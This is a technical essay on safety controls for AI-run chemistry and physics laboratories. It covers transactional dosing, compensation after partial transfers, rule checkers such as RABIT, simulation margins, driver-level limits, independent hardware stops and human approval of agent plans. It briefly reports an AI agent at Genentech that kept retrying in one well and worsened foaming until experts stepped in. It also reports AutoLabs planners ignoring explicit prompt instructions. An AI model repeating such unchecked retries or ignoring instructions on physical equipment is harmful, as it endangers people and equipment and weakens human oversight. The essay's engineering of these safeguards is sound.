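Small errors can add up even when every confirmation is within its tolerance. If the system accepts any dose within 0.2 mL of its target and the pump always delivers 0.2 mL too much, a 75 mL addition made in fifteen doses delivers 3 mL more than recorded. The estimate of unreacted reagent is then 3 mL too low. The software should therefore check the running total as well as each dose.

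### Why rollback does not empty the reactor

When the pump stops at 3 mL, a literal rollback would restore the old entries of 170 mL in the reactor and 200 mL in the bottle, and both would be wrong. The reactor holds 173 mL, including 11 mL of unreacted reagent, but the restored record lists only 8 mL of reagent. If the planner repeats the request for 5 mL, the system calculates a worst case of 86 °C and approves the dose, although the true worst case is 92 °C. If the pump stops at 3 mL twice before it completes a dose, the true worst case reaches 98 °C.

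*UniLabOS* does not explain how the software records a partial transfer. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after a failure but doesn't define it for a chemical already in a vessel. A better record would keep the failed request and add a new entry for the 3 mL, noting how uncertain the amount is. Gray points out that accountants have long worked this way, never altering the books and correcting a mistake by adding another entry.

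The liquid also needs a correction. In a 2006 interview, *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (The Register), Gray gave the example of drilling a hole in metal. He explained that the hole can't be un-drilled, so the only remedy is a new transaction that reverses the effects of the old one as well as possible, which engineers call compensation.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned compensation into a method for long transactions. A saga is a series of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits separately. The programmer also supplies a compensating transaction, Cᵢ, for each step that the system may have to reverse. The system guarantees that it will either complete the whole series or run:

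T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In their airline example, each step reserves a seat on a different flight. To cancel a reservation, the system subtracts one from the current number of reserved seats rather than restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. The laboratory should likewise add 3 mL to the reactor's present total, because another job may have changed it since the dose began.

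The reverse order also suits a reactor. Suppose T₁ starts the stirrer, T₂ starts the coolant and T₃ adds the reagent. If a later step fails, C₃ deals with the reagent first, perhaps by waiting until it has reacted. C₂ then stops the coolant, and C₁ stops the stirrer last. Switching everything off at once would leave the reagent warm, unmixed and without cooling.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system completes the missing steps instead of undoing the finished ones. In the lab, once the system has identified why the pump stopped and rerun the test, it could deliver the remaining 2 mL. If the pump is broken, the system could keep stirring and cooling until the 3 mL has reacted, or dilute the mixture with cold solvent. It could also add a quench, a substance that stops the reaction. Each of these is a new physical operation that needs its own test. A quench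 may release heat, and it needs a separate pump if the dosing pump has failed.

Compensation can also fail, so Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for programmers, recommends writing the compensating steps so that the system can safely repeat them. If the system loses contact and sends "Add 20 mL of solvent" twice, the reactor goes from 173 to 213 mL and exceeds its limit of 200 mL. "Fill the reactor to 193 mL" has the same effect however often the system sends it, provided that the level reading is correct.

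The software must also be able to compensate after a crash. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that an ordinary database can roll back from its log alone, but a saga also needs the program for each compensating transaction. They suggest storing these programs in the database before the steps that may need them. A laboratory should likewise store its compensating procedures before the pump starts, because a planner that has to devise a quench during an emergency may get it wrong.

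Gray suggests that, if all else fails, the compensating transaction can send a person a message asking for help. At night, the reactor also needs a safe state it can stay in until that person can help.

### Points of no return

A laboratory can reduce its need for compensation by doing the irreversible part of an operation as late as possible. To dose the reactor, a syringe pump could first draw 5 mL from the bottle while its valve to the reactor stays shut. The system can still cancel then by sending the reagent to a waste container. Opening the valve is irreversible, so the system should finish every check it can beforehand, including the identity of the bottle and the amount in the syringe. This applies Gray's advice to postpone real actions on a small scale.

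The system can also commit in stages. For a 5 mL dose, it might add 1 mL, wait for it to react, and add the other 4 mL only if the temperature is as expected. Each stage is a transaction with its own test and confirmation, and a failure in the first leaves less reagent to deal with. This takes longer, and it won't work for a reaction that needs the whole dose at once.

Researchers who build AI agents have begun to sort actions by how well software can reverse them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Drawing reagent into a syringe would be compensable, adding it to the reactor would be partially compensable, and flash heating a sample would be non-compensable. An action's class can also depend on the state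 of the bench. Diluting the reactor's contents is a possible remedy at 173 mL, but not at 199 mL, when the reactor is almost full.

Software agents often lack this information. UniLabOS connects its language model to the laboratory through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to tools. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), the protocol lets providers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these marks do not directly specify an action that would reverse the tool's effect, what that action costs, or how long it remains possible. The time limit matters especially in chemistry, where a quench may help only in the first minute. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Laboratories that adopt such agents will probably have to supply their own rollback mechanisms.

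### When conditions change after the check

*Safe-SDL* reads the sensors before it simulates and tests an operation, so there is a delay before the pump starts. The locks keep other programs from interfering during this delay, but they can't stop a person from closing a tap or a coolant pump from failing. The reaction also continues, so conditions may no longer match the sensor readings when the pump starts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

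The delay may be longest for the most dangerous operations. *Safe-SDL* recommends simple models, which take less than a second, for routine work and slower, more detailed ones for high-risk work. Suppose a detailed simulation takes four minutes and a coolant hose kinks after two. The snapshot, taken before the kink, shows normal flow, so the test passes and the pump starts adding reagent to a reactor without cooling.

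*Safe-SDL* monitors the operation and aborts it if the readings differ significantly from the prediction, but by then some reagent has gone in. If the fault takes 30 seconds to show up in the temperature, the pump has already delivered 1 mL. The system should therefore read the important sensors again just before the pump starts, and repeat the simulation if a value has moved outside the range the test covered. The approval could also expire after a set time, so that a job delayed by a slow network cannot run on an outdated approval.

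The coolant may still fail in the fraction of a second between the last reading and the first movement, or halfway through the dose. The controller next to the pump can check the flow continuously, so it should itself enforce the domain's minimum coolant flow.

Some tests stay valid longer than others. The worst-case figure of 86 °C assumes that the cooling fails, so a kinked hose doesn't change it. A test based on the temperature expected with normal cooling would become invalid as soon as the hose kinked. A team can reduce the problem by basing its tests on conditions that cannot change quickly.

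### Locks left by a crashed program

Suppose the program that manages the dose crashes while the pump is running. It can no longer release its locks on the reactor, the pump and the bottle. If the locks stay in place, no other program can use the reactor, even to cool it. *Safe-SDL* releases locks in the Confirm phase but does not explain what happens to them after a crash.

Software often uses locks that expire unless the program holding them keeps renewing them, so that a crashed program can't block others indefinitely. This can be dangerous in a laboratory, because the pump may keep running after the program has crashed. If the lock expired after 30 seconds, the next job might start to empty the reactor or lower the arm into it while reagent was still flowing in.

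It would be safer to pass an expired lock to a recovery program, which would read the log, stop the pump, measure the reactor's contents and carry out any compensation before releasing the equipment. Commands that stop the pump or keep the coolant running should not need a lock, so that a crash can never block them.

The first program may also have been only slow, not crashed. If it resumes after the recovery program has taken over, both programs may control the same pump. To prevent this, the system can give each new lock a higher number than the last and attach that number to every command sent under the lock. The pump's controller then ignores commands with an old number.

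Long reactions also raise the question of how long a job should keep its locks. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* argues that it is unreasonable to make other transactions wait for a long one to commit, and that they need access to its uncommitted data. A saga allows this by committing each step separately. Gray similarly proposes that a "sleeping" transaction, such as a travel booking waiting for the customer, should hold no locks. A six-hour reaction may need no commands for most of that time, but it still occupies its vessel. The laboratory can release the pump and the arm after the dose, but must keep the reactor locked until the reaction is over and the contents are safe to handle.

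### UniLabOS in four laboratories

*UniLabOS* describes demonstrations of its software in four settings. The simplest was a single liquid-handling workstation, where a language model looked up what was on the deck, planned an experiment and called the tools to carry it out. The software simplified the model's task by offering whole operations, such as "transfer" and "mix", instead of separate commands to draw up and release liquid. Before a run, a simulator could track the volumes and check the planned movements for collisions. The paper does not report how many plans the model produced or how many the simulator rejected.

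In the second study, a set of connected devices carried out a two-step organic synthesis. An aldehyde reacted with a Grignard reagent, which reacts vigorously with water, and the resulting alcohol then reacted with an acyl chloride to form an ester. The system also quenched, washed and purified the mixture, producing 5.3 g of product. Nuclear magnetic resonance, a method for identifying molecules, confirmed the product's purity. This one successful batch shows that the software can coordinate a demanding procedure, but not how it would handle a blocked tube or a partial dose.

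The third study came closest to testing a fault. Three workstations, each run by a separate computer, made and tested battery electrolytes: a sealed glovebox for mixing them, a station for assembling coin cells, and an array for testing the cells. The developers disconnected the assembly computer from the network, and the central scheduler detected the loss of that computer's heartbeat, a regular signal showing that it was still connected. The scheduler paused the tasks that depended on the assembly station while the mixing station kept working. When the connection returned, the scheduler and the assembly computer exchanged messages to reconcile their records.

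This is useful evidence that a network fault at one station need not stop the others or corrupt the shared record. But the paper does not report how long the connection was down, how many times the developers repeated the test, or whether the station was moving any material at the time. UniLabOS is designed to let a local computer continue with its queued tasks when the network fails, so material may move while the central record is not being updated. A disconnection halfway through a transfer is hard to handle, and pausing a queue would not stop a reaction that had already begun.

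The fourth study used sensor data to protect a catalyst in a device that splits water with electricity. The device normally ran at a constant current of 1.5 A. When the dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, a remote computer switched it to a constant 1.82 volts, and the current fell to about 0.69 A. The water flow increased to improve the water's quality, and the system returned to normal once the reading settled. The paper later cites this experiment as evidence that control continues when the connection to the central host fails, but its account of the experiment mentions no such failure.

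None of the four studies counted failed transfers, false confirmations or rollbacks, or compared the system with one that did not use transactions. *UniLabOS* claims that physical execution stays within safe bounds even if an agent's plan is flawed, but it reports no trial that tested the system with dangerous plans. It lists automatic recovery from physical faults as future work. *Safe-SDL*, in its discussion of UniLabOS, describes a rejected catalyst addition that does not appear in the UniLabOS paper.

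## Checking a command by rules and simulation before it runs

A transactional protocol needs software that can approve or refuse a dose before the pump starts. The simplest kind checks the command against a list of rules about the current state of the equipment, such as whether a door is open. A simulation also predicts what the command will do. Developers can instead ask the planner to review its own plan, which is easier to set up but gives weaker protection.

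### Rules that cover several devices

At the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, a robot arm broke the glass door of a dosing device because a programmer had left out the command to open it first. Limits built into each device could not have prevented this, because the arm's controller has no information about the door. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes software that checks every command against rules covering all the devices on the bench.

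The team took its rules from three months of recorded commands, the checks in existing scripts, and the laboratory's researchers, and followed the researchers when the sources disagreed. Eleven of the rules should suit most laboratories. Four are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that allows liquid into a container only if the container already holds a solid. That rule would stop the invented bench from putting solvent into its empty reactor, so it makes sense to keep local rules separate from general ones.

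RABIT sorts equipment into containers, robot arms, dosing systems and "action devices", such as hotplates and centrifuges. Each type has state variables, such as whether a door is open or a gripper is holding something. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true afterwards. Before an arm moves into a device, the device's door must be open, and afterwards the state records that the arm is inside. A second rule uses that record to keep the door from closing on the arm. The invented bench's domain has the same two rules for its balance.

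A tracing program intercepts each command on its way from the experiment's Python script to the device. RABIT first checks the command's preconditions against the current state. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, it also checks the path for collisions. It then computes the expected state, lets the command run, and queries the devices for their actual state. If the two states differ, it reports a malfunction.

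Any failed check stops the experiment, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can be dangerous, for instance if it leaves a robot arm holding a volatile substance where somebody may bump into the arm. Halting a script may also leave a hotplate running at its last setting.

Checking the rules alone added about 0.03 seconds to each command. The simulator raised the delay to about 2 seconds, mainly because every check called up a graphical interface in a virtual machine. The developers planned to bypass the interface. Even with the 2-second delay, a laboratory that carries out one operation a minute would lose only about 3 percent of its time.

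### Sixteen deliberate bugs

A fault in the checking software could cause a collision, so the team tested it in stages. They first used a simulator for the Hein Lab's arm, adding the surrounding devices as solid boxes. They then used a testbed with two inexpensive arms and devices made from cardboard or toys. In one of the practice routines described in Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, both arms work at once in separate areas. The team used RABIT on the real equipment only after these two stages.

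On the simulator and the testbed, RABIT detected every violation that the developers designed to trigger one of its rules. For a harder test, they asked a collaborator to act as an inexperienced programmer and put bugs into working scripts by deleting commands, reordering them or changing coordinates. RABIT detected 8 of the 16 bugs. After the developers modified RABIT, it detected 12, and the simulator caught one more. There were no false alarms.

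Most of RABIT's misses came from gaps in its information. It did not detect a collision between the two arms because converting their positions to shared coordinates gave an average error of 3 cm. The developers solved this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a virtual wall between them. In another case, RABIT checked the position of the gripper but not the vial hanging below it, and the vial hit the platform. The developers corrected this by including the held object in the arm's dimensions.

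Two other faults are harder to detect with rules about commands. When a script left out the step that picks up a vial, the arm carried out the rest of the experiment without one, because the gripper had no sensor to detect whether it held anything. In another script, one arm skipped a move to an impossible position without reporting an error. If the skipped move would have taken the arm around an obstacle, the next command can send it straight into the obstacle. The simulator caught this fault by checking the path the arm would actually take.

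The modified rules caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. These priorities are sensible, although a spill may be worse than a broken instrument in a laboratory that handles toxic materials. The final detection rate of 81 percent probably overstates the tool's performance, since the developers improved it using the same bugs. They also left the equipment's existing safety checks on, and they warn against treating the figure as a rate for real laboratories.

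Setting up the rules takes work and can introduce mistakes. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the developers then spent about four hours debugging the entries. One coordinate had a minus sign instead of a plus, an error that could make the software approve a movement that causes a collision. At a second laboratory, the developers found that most devices fitted their four types, but that irregular shapes and instruments that do several things at once would need further work. RABIT also did not account for people near the arm.

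### What different simulations can detect

A simulation that includes the right quantities can predict how full a vessel will be at the end of a plan or how hot it will get, which rules about doors and grippers cannot do.

| Simulation | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric collision check | Shapes and positions of the arm, its load and the devices | A path through a closed door or into a wall | Objects that somebody has moved |
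| Volume tracking | Starting volumes and a record of every transfer | An overfilled vial, or a pump drawing from an empty bottle | Leaks, air bubbles and wrongly labelled liquids |
| Simple thermal model | Heat of reaction, reaction rate and heat transfer through the wall | Overheating, or a build-up of unreacted reagent | Local hot spots and unexpected reactions |
| Detailed physics | Exact shapes, material properties and much more computing time | Poor mixing, hot spots or a vial slipping in the gripper | Anything missing from its equations or data |

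A geometric check tests a series of positions along the arm's path, so it can miss a collision that occurs between two of them. If the software tests a position for every 100 milliseconds of travel, an arm at 0.4 m/s moves 4 cm between tests. A 3 cm wide vial carried by the arm could be on one side of a thin glass door at one test and on the other side at the next, and the software would find no collision. Testing every 10 milliseconds reduces the gap to 4 mm.

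Simple shapes make the calculation faster but less accurate. The Hein Lab researcher who tried RABIT pointed out that a centrifuge looks more like a hemisphere than a box. If its radius is 15 cm, the upper corners of a box drawn around it are 11 cm from its surface, so the software would refuse some safe paths through empty air. This is inconvenient, but leaving a bump on top of an instrument outside its box is dangerous because the software could allow the robot to hit it.

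Volume tracking needs little more than addition and subtraction, and it is most useful when the software simulates the whole plan in advance. In the hypothetical reactor, the seven 15 mL doses would exceed the 200 mL limit. If the software checked the limit only before each dose, it would approve three and refuse the fourth, leaving the chemist with an unfinished batch. Simulating all seven at the start would reveal the problem while the planner could still choose a smaller recipe.

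A thermal model calculates how fast the temperature is changing, uses that to estimate the temperature a second or so later, and repeats. Simulating the dosed reactor this way requires the reaction rate, which the pump's filter did not need. For an unfamiliar reaction, the filter's cruder worst-case calculation may therefore be more trustworthy than the simulation.

Detailed simulations divide a liquid into many small cells or calculate the forces wherever two objects touch. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes software that lets an AI agent control a simulated arm in the physics engine MuJoCo, and then control the real arm with the same code after the user changes one setting. This makes it easy to rehearse a task but also to switch to real hardware by mistake, so a laboratory should restrict who can change that setting.

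Any of these models can stop matching the real bench if it is not updated with fresh sensor data. RABIT's simulator treats the surrounding devices as stationary. If a cleaner moves a hotplate by 5 cm, the software will keep checking paths around the hotplate's old position. A camera could update the model, but the camera's errors would then carry over into it.

### From prediction error to a safety margin

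No simulation is exact, so the check should add an allowance for error to the prediction before comparing it with the limit. One way to choose the allowance is to look at how far past predictions were off.

Suppose the planner issues a command to heat a finished batch, with no unreacted reagent left in it, to 85 °C. The contents will overshoot this target because the jacket is hotter than they are, and the thermal model predicts a peak of 88 °C. In 19 earlier heatings, most of the measured peaks were within 1 °C of the prediction, but one was 3 °C higher. Adding this largest error to the predicted peak gives 91 °C, which is above the bench's limit of 90 °C, so the software rejects the command. With a target of 83 °C, the model predicts a peak of 86 °C, the total is 89 °C, and the command passes. The 90 °C limit already allows for errors in the temperature probe, so the 3 °C margin only has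 to cover errors in the model.

If the allowance is the largest error from 19 earlier heatings, a similar heating has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it, because its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20. With 99 earlier heatings, the chance would be 1 in 100. These figures no longer hold if the planner changes the solvent or halves the volume, because the old errors may be a poor guide to the new ones.

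The planner can also weaken the margin accidentally by retrying rejected commands. If it keeps adjusting a command until one version passes, that version will tend to be one whose safety the model overestimates. The team can limit the number of attempts or require a larger margin after each rejection.

Some errors grow with the size of the operation. If the actual rise could be 10 percent more than the bench's figure of 2 °C per millilitre, 15 mL of unreacted reagent could raise the temperature from 60 to 93 °C instead of 90 °C. A fixed margin would be unnecessarily strict for small doses and inadequate for large ones. It is better to calculate with 2.2 °C per millilitre, which lowers the limit at 60 °C to about 13.6 mL.

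Comparing each prediction with the outcome can show when a model has stopped being reliable. RABIT checks whether the expected and actual states match exactly, which works for doors and switches. Temperatures need a tolerance, but a tolerance alone can hide a slow change. If five heatings in a row peak at 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 °C above the prediction, each error is within the 3 °C tolerance, but the errors are all in the same direction and growing.

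A cumulative sum can detect this. The software subtracts a small amount from each error, here 0.5 °C, and adds what is left to a running total that cannot fall below zero. An alarm set at 3 °C goes off after the fifth heating, when the total reaches 3.7 °C, before any single error has exceeded the allowance. The cause might be a faulty jacket sensor, or solvent that has evaporated and left less liquid to heat. The software should stop approving heatings until somebody has found the cause. Adjusting the model to fit the new readings could conceal the fault.

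### When the planner checks its own work

A language model can find some of its own mistakes, as AutoDNA's coding agent did when it noticed a missing transfer of reagent. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of self-checking helps. The system, built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's written request into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot. A supervising agent assigns parts of the task to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, choose steps such as heating and stirring, and write the final procedure.

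Another agent then reviews the result. In a guided check, the software prompts it with a separate question about each common type of error, such as whether the procedure uses the right set of vials. In an unguided check, the agent receives the whole conversation and the finished procedure, looks for any mistakes and can revise the steps up to five times.

The researchers tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, running each version ten times. Some versions used only GPT-4o, some used only o3-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, and others combined the two. The researchers compared each procedure with one they had written by hand.

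Unguided checks reduced the error in chemical amounts by 37 percent in the weakest version and by more than half in all the others. Guided checks did more to improve the choice of steps. But the unguided reviewer always used a reasoning model, even when checking GPT-4o's work, so part of the reduction in error probably came from a better model doing the arithmetic. Switching the agents themselves to the reasoning model reduced errors in amounts by 75 to 83 percent on the harder experiments.

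The best version had a normalised error of about 0.03 in the amounts. If the correct amounts ranged from 0 to 10 mL, that would be a typical error of 0.3 mL. The same score could also come from 99 exact amounts and one that was wrong by 3 mL. Such an average is useful for comparing planners, but a laboratory has to guard against individual large errors.

GPT-4o mistakenly treated a stock solution containing 1 percent ethylene carbonate as pure. An example procedure for another experiment left out the stirring and never returned the heated plate to room temperature. The versions that used the reasoning model throughout often added water in several steps, despite instructions against this in both the main prompt and the self-checks. The extra steps did no chemical harm, but such a planner might also fail to follow an instruction about a dangerous reagent.

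A reviewer that reads the same conversation as the planner can repeat the planner's mistake. If both treat a concentrated solution as dilute, a second calculation will give the same wrong dose. An independent check should take the concentration from the laboratory's own records and the temperature from a sensor, and apply the limits in ordinary code that the planner cannot change. Engineers can test such code thoroughly and sometimes prove it correct. The check would still be wrong if a bottle were mislabelled, because it depends on the records.

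In AutoLabs, language models write the procedure in a simple format, and ordinary code with fixed rules converts it into the file that controls the robot. Panapitiya and colleagues report that this conversion is perfectly accurate. A similar program could reject any procedure that turns on a heater and never turns it off.

Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, describes a similar division of work. When an arm failed to find a tube rack in its expected place, the company's LINQ platform prompted Anthropic's Claude model to diagnose the problem and propose a fix. LINQ then assessed the proposal, changed the schedule and carried out the fix. The company demonstrated this on its own equipment and does not say how often LINQ has rejected a bad proposal.

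### Limits in the instrument's driver

Automata's demonstration used the Model Hardware Standard. Anthropic began developing this specification with the Janelia Research Campus and opened it to selected laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Anthropic wants it to replace the custom software that now connects each instrument to an AI agent. The standard uses a driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. Its basic commands are "read", for example to get a temperature, and "write", to set one.

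The driver also holds information that an agent could not find in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write this in plain language, or an agent interviews them and fills it in. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. According to Strands Agents, which is adding support for the standard, devices can declare bounds, emergency stops and interlocks (conditions that block an action until they are met). Agents work within these "by default", so users may be able to switch them off.

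It makes sense to enforce limits below the agent, because the agent is not always involved when a command runs. Anthropic explains that agents can write scripts that chain commands for several devices, which then run without the agent reasoning about each step. A limit that existed only in the agent's instructions would not protect against a mistake in the script.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the standard much as the Hein Lab tested RABIT. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, they set up six faults on a bench with a liquid handler, a plate reader, an arm and cameras: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. RABIT had failed to detect a missing vial, and the cameras at Carnegie Mellon may explain why this system caught the missing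 plate.

All six faults involved equipment that was not ready, and none involved a command that the equipment could carry out but should not, such as adding a whole charge of reagent at once. A trial at the biotechnology company Genentech shows why that matters. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude mistook errors caused by bubbles for software failures and responded in a way that made more foam, until human experts stepped in. According to noze, the agent had retried in the same well with different settings. A rule against repeated attempts in one well would have stopped it, but limits on individual settings probably would not have, because each attempt could be within the permitted range.

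Outsiders cannot yet examine how the limits work. At the end of August, noze found no public specification, no compliance tests and no written security model. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that Anthropic had not announced who would govern the standard. Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, and it plans to develop further safety evaluations with its partners before releasing the standard as open source.

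Even with a well-designed driver, the laboratory still has much of the work to do. The driver for the invented reactor's jacket could reject any setting above 90 °C, but the dosing limit depends on data from several devices and on the heat of the particular reaction. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to write such a limit. The team would have to write it themselves, test it with deliberately bad commands, and check it again whenever somebody changed the reagent.

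## Independent stops, verified code and human approval

A limit in an instrument's driver works only while the computer running the driver works and the readings it receives are correct. If the computer freezes halfway through a dose, the pump may keep carrying out its last command. Chemical, nuclear, and oil and gas plants guard against such failures with safety instrumented functions. Each is a separate chain of sensor, logic and actuator that brings equipment to a safe state when a predefined condition occurs.

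### A stop that does not need the planner

On the invented bench, one such function could respond to a loss of cooling. A switch in the coolant line opens when the flow falls below 2 litres per minute. A relay then cuts the current to a valve at the reactor's reagent inlet, and a spring closes the valve. The stirrer and coolant pump are on another circuit, so they keep running if they still work. The signal never passes through the planner, the orchestration software or the filter.

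The valve needs current to stay open, so a broken wire or a blown fuse also closes it, which will sometimes interrupt a good experiment. If the valve instead needed current to close, a broken wire would go unnoticed until the cooling failed and the valve stayed open.

Suppose the flow switch takes one second to respond, and the relay and valve together take another second. The filter lets the pump run at up to 10 mL per minute, so up to about a third of a millilitre enters before the valve shuts, which raises the worst-case temperature by 0.7 °C. Because the valve is at the inlet, it also holds back the liquid in the tubing.

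A temperature switch set at 90 °C would be a poor substitute for the flow switch, because unreacted reagent could still release heat after it trips. The flow switch acts earlier, but it can't remove excess reagent already added because of a faulty pump record, so the team would still want the small dosing syringe and other passive protections.

Any part the function shares with the rest of the system makes it less independent. If it used the filter's own flow meter, and that meter stuck at 3 litres per minute, neither the function nor the filter would detect a failed coolant pump. If it sent its stop command through the dosing pump's controller, a fault in that controller would block the command. The team therefore gives the function its own sensor, logic and valve, and keeps its settings off the network so that the planner cannot change them. Someone also has to test the function, because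 a valve that has not moved for a year may stick. One test is to shut the coolant tap while harmless solvent runs through the dosing line.

### One requirement on an inspection robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a software version of a safety instrumented function at the University of Manchester. The intended use was routine inspections at a UK nuclear site, where radiation and contamination endanger people. Their robot was a Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled robot with a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Its navigation software estimates the robot's position and plans its path, and runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common set of tools for connecting robot programs. Errors in the position estimates can bring the robot too close to an obstacle.

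The researchers chose a single requirement from an earlier hazard analysis: the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The safety program that enforces this has one rule. When its list of beliefs includes "too close", it sends a stop signal and adds "stopped" to the list. A Java program adds "too close" if the shortest distance in the laser scan is under 5 cm. A third program, the interceptor, stands between the navigation software and the wheels. It normally forwards each speed command, but after a stop signal it sends a speed of zero instead.

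The design calls for two independent systems, ideally with separate computers and duplicate sensors. In the prototype they shared the LiDAR, the computer and some of the ROS software, so neither would detect an obstacle that the laser missed. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a hardware cut-off could do the present job. They chose software because they want later versions to do things that a switch cannot, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

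### From "immediately" to "eventually"

To check the safety program, the researchers first had to express the requirement in logic. They wrote it in a restricted form of English, and a tool called FRET translated it:

G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "at all times" and F means "now or at some later time", so the formula requires that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops. The original requirement was to stop immediately, but the researchers' checking tool cannot handle explicit deadlines. A robot that stopped after ten seconds would satisfy the formula, although at 0.4 m/s it would cover the 5 cm in an eighth of a second. *Safe-SDL* describes the property as a stop "within the specified time bound", which is stronger than what the researchers checked.

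They used a model checker, a program that follows every sequence of steps a system can take and looks for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it prints the steps. Ordinary tests cover only the sequences somebody thought to try.

Suppose a reactor's coolant flow is normal or low, its inlet valve is open or closed, and its software is in dosing or cleaning mode, which makes eight combinations. If the software checks the flow only when the valve opens in dosing mode, the valve can open during cleaning while the flow is low and stay open when the mode changes to dosing, so that reagent runs into the reactor without enough cooling. A model checker would find this sequence, but a person testing the software might never try those steps in that order.

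Adding ten two-valued variables would raise the number of combinations from eight to 8,192, and a continuous quantity such as temperature has to be divided into ranges before it can be included. *Safe-SDL* therefore recommends keeping the critical logic small enough to verify and testing the rest by conventional means.

### What the proofs cover

The Manchester team's model checker runs the same safety program as the robot, but with modelled surroundings. The researchers replaced the LiDAR with code that supplies beliefs directly to the program. They report that whenever the program believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped.

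That result is narrow, because the program adds the belief "stopped" after sending the stop signal, without confirmation from a wheel sensor. If the interceptor had crashed, the robot could keep driving after the program added "stopped", and the property would still hold.

The published extract of the verification code supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". If the complete code does the same, the situation the property covers never arose, and the property held trivially. The rule is probably correct anyway because it is so short, but a check like this should include a deliberately broken rule to confirm that the checker can detect a violation.

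The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, to prove that the interceptor always sets the speed to zero when a stop is requested and otherwise passes each command unchanged. The proof applies to a simplified version they wrote in Dafny, which may not match the Python program the robot runs. In the Dafny version, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, but the paper describes the robot moving again once stop signals no longer arrive.

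If the description is right, a crash of the safety program would leave the robot free to drive, because the interceptor allows motion when it receives no signal. The bench's spring-loaded valve defaults to its safe state instead. The interceptor could do the same by requiring a regular "all clear" signal and stopping the wheels if one doesn't arrive.

The researchers also tested the whole system in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its start. The safety program stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings, and the program still intervened several times afterwards. In a physical laboratory, they set out cones and barrels, moved some from their mapped positions and shifted others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The paper does not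 give the number of trials, the stopping distances or the number of obstacles the LiDAR missed.

These tests matter because the proofs take the belief "too close" as given and can't establish whether it is correct. The published code, for example, compares the LiDAR's shortest reading with 5 cm. Unless other software corrects for the sensor's position, that reading is the distance from the LiDAR, not from the edge of the robot. Benjumea and colleagues list perception errors, message delays and uncertain actuators as outside their guarantee, and neither the operating system nor the software container they used has a safety certificate. They add that a stopped robot isn't necessarily safe, since it may have stopped beside a hazard.

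For the bench's coolant function, the team could prove that the relay logic always cuts the current when the flow switch opens. That proof wouldn't establish the two-second response, which the team has to measure on the actual switch and valve, and again as those parts age.

### Plans that wait for a person

An independent stop responds to one condition that somebody foresaw. Laboratories also rely on people to notice when a plan is unwise for a reason no rule covers.

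*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software that makes such a review possible. Many AI agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so nobody can inspect the whole procedure beforehand. Osprey writes a complete plan first and shows which steps depend on which. The user can then approve, edit or reject individual steps. When the software pauses for approval, it saves its state so that it can resume later.

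The Osprey framework runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, where a particle accelerator supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. In one demonstration, a user asked how the size of the electron beam changed as the magnets in certain devices moved closer together and then apart. Osprey looked up the range of magnet gaps over the previous three days and wrote a script that stepped through 30 positions in each direction and measured the beam five times at each. An expert would have needed a couple of hours to prepare this by hand.

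At this facility, every step that controls the machine needs explicit approval. *Safe-SDL* describes this as a general property of Osprey and adds that the plans come with safety assessments and confidence figures. Hellert and colleagues don't describe any confidence figures, and users of their framework can turn approval on or off with a typed command while the system is running. A laboratory that depends on approval should control who can change that setting. Their paper also has no data on how many bad plans the operators caught.

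A more cautious account comes from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which runs the Advanced Photon Source, another X-ray facility. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise building physical limits into the firmware, the control library or the tools that an agent calls, rather than relying on the agent to enforce them. The agent should have exclusive control while it moves equipment, so that two programs don't compete, but an operator must be able to override it at once. They also recommend limiting which commands the agent may send and how often.

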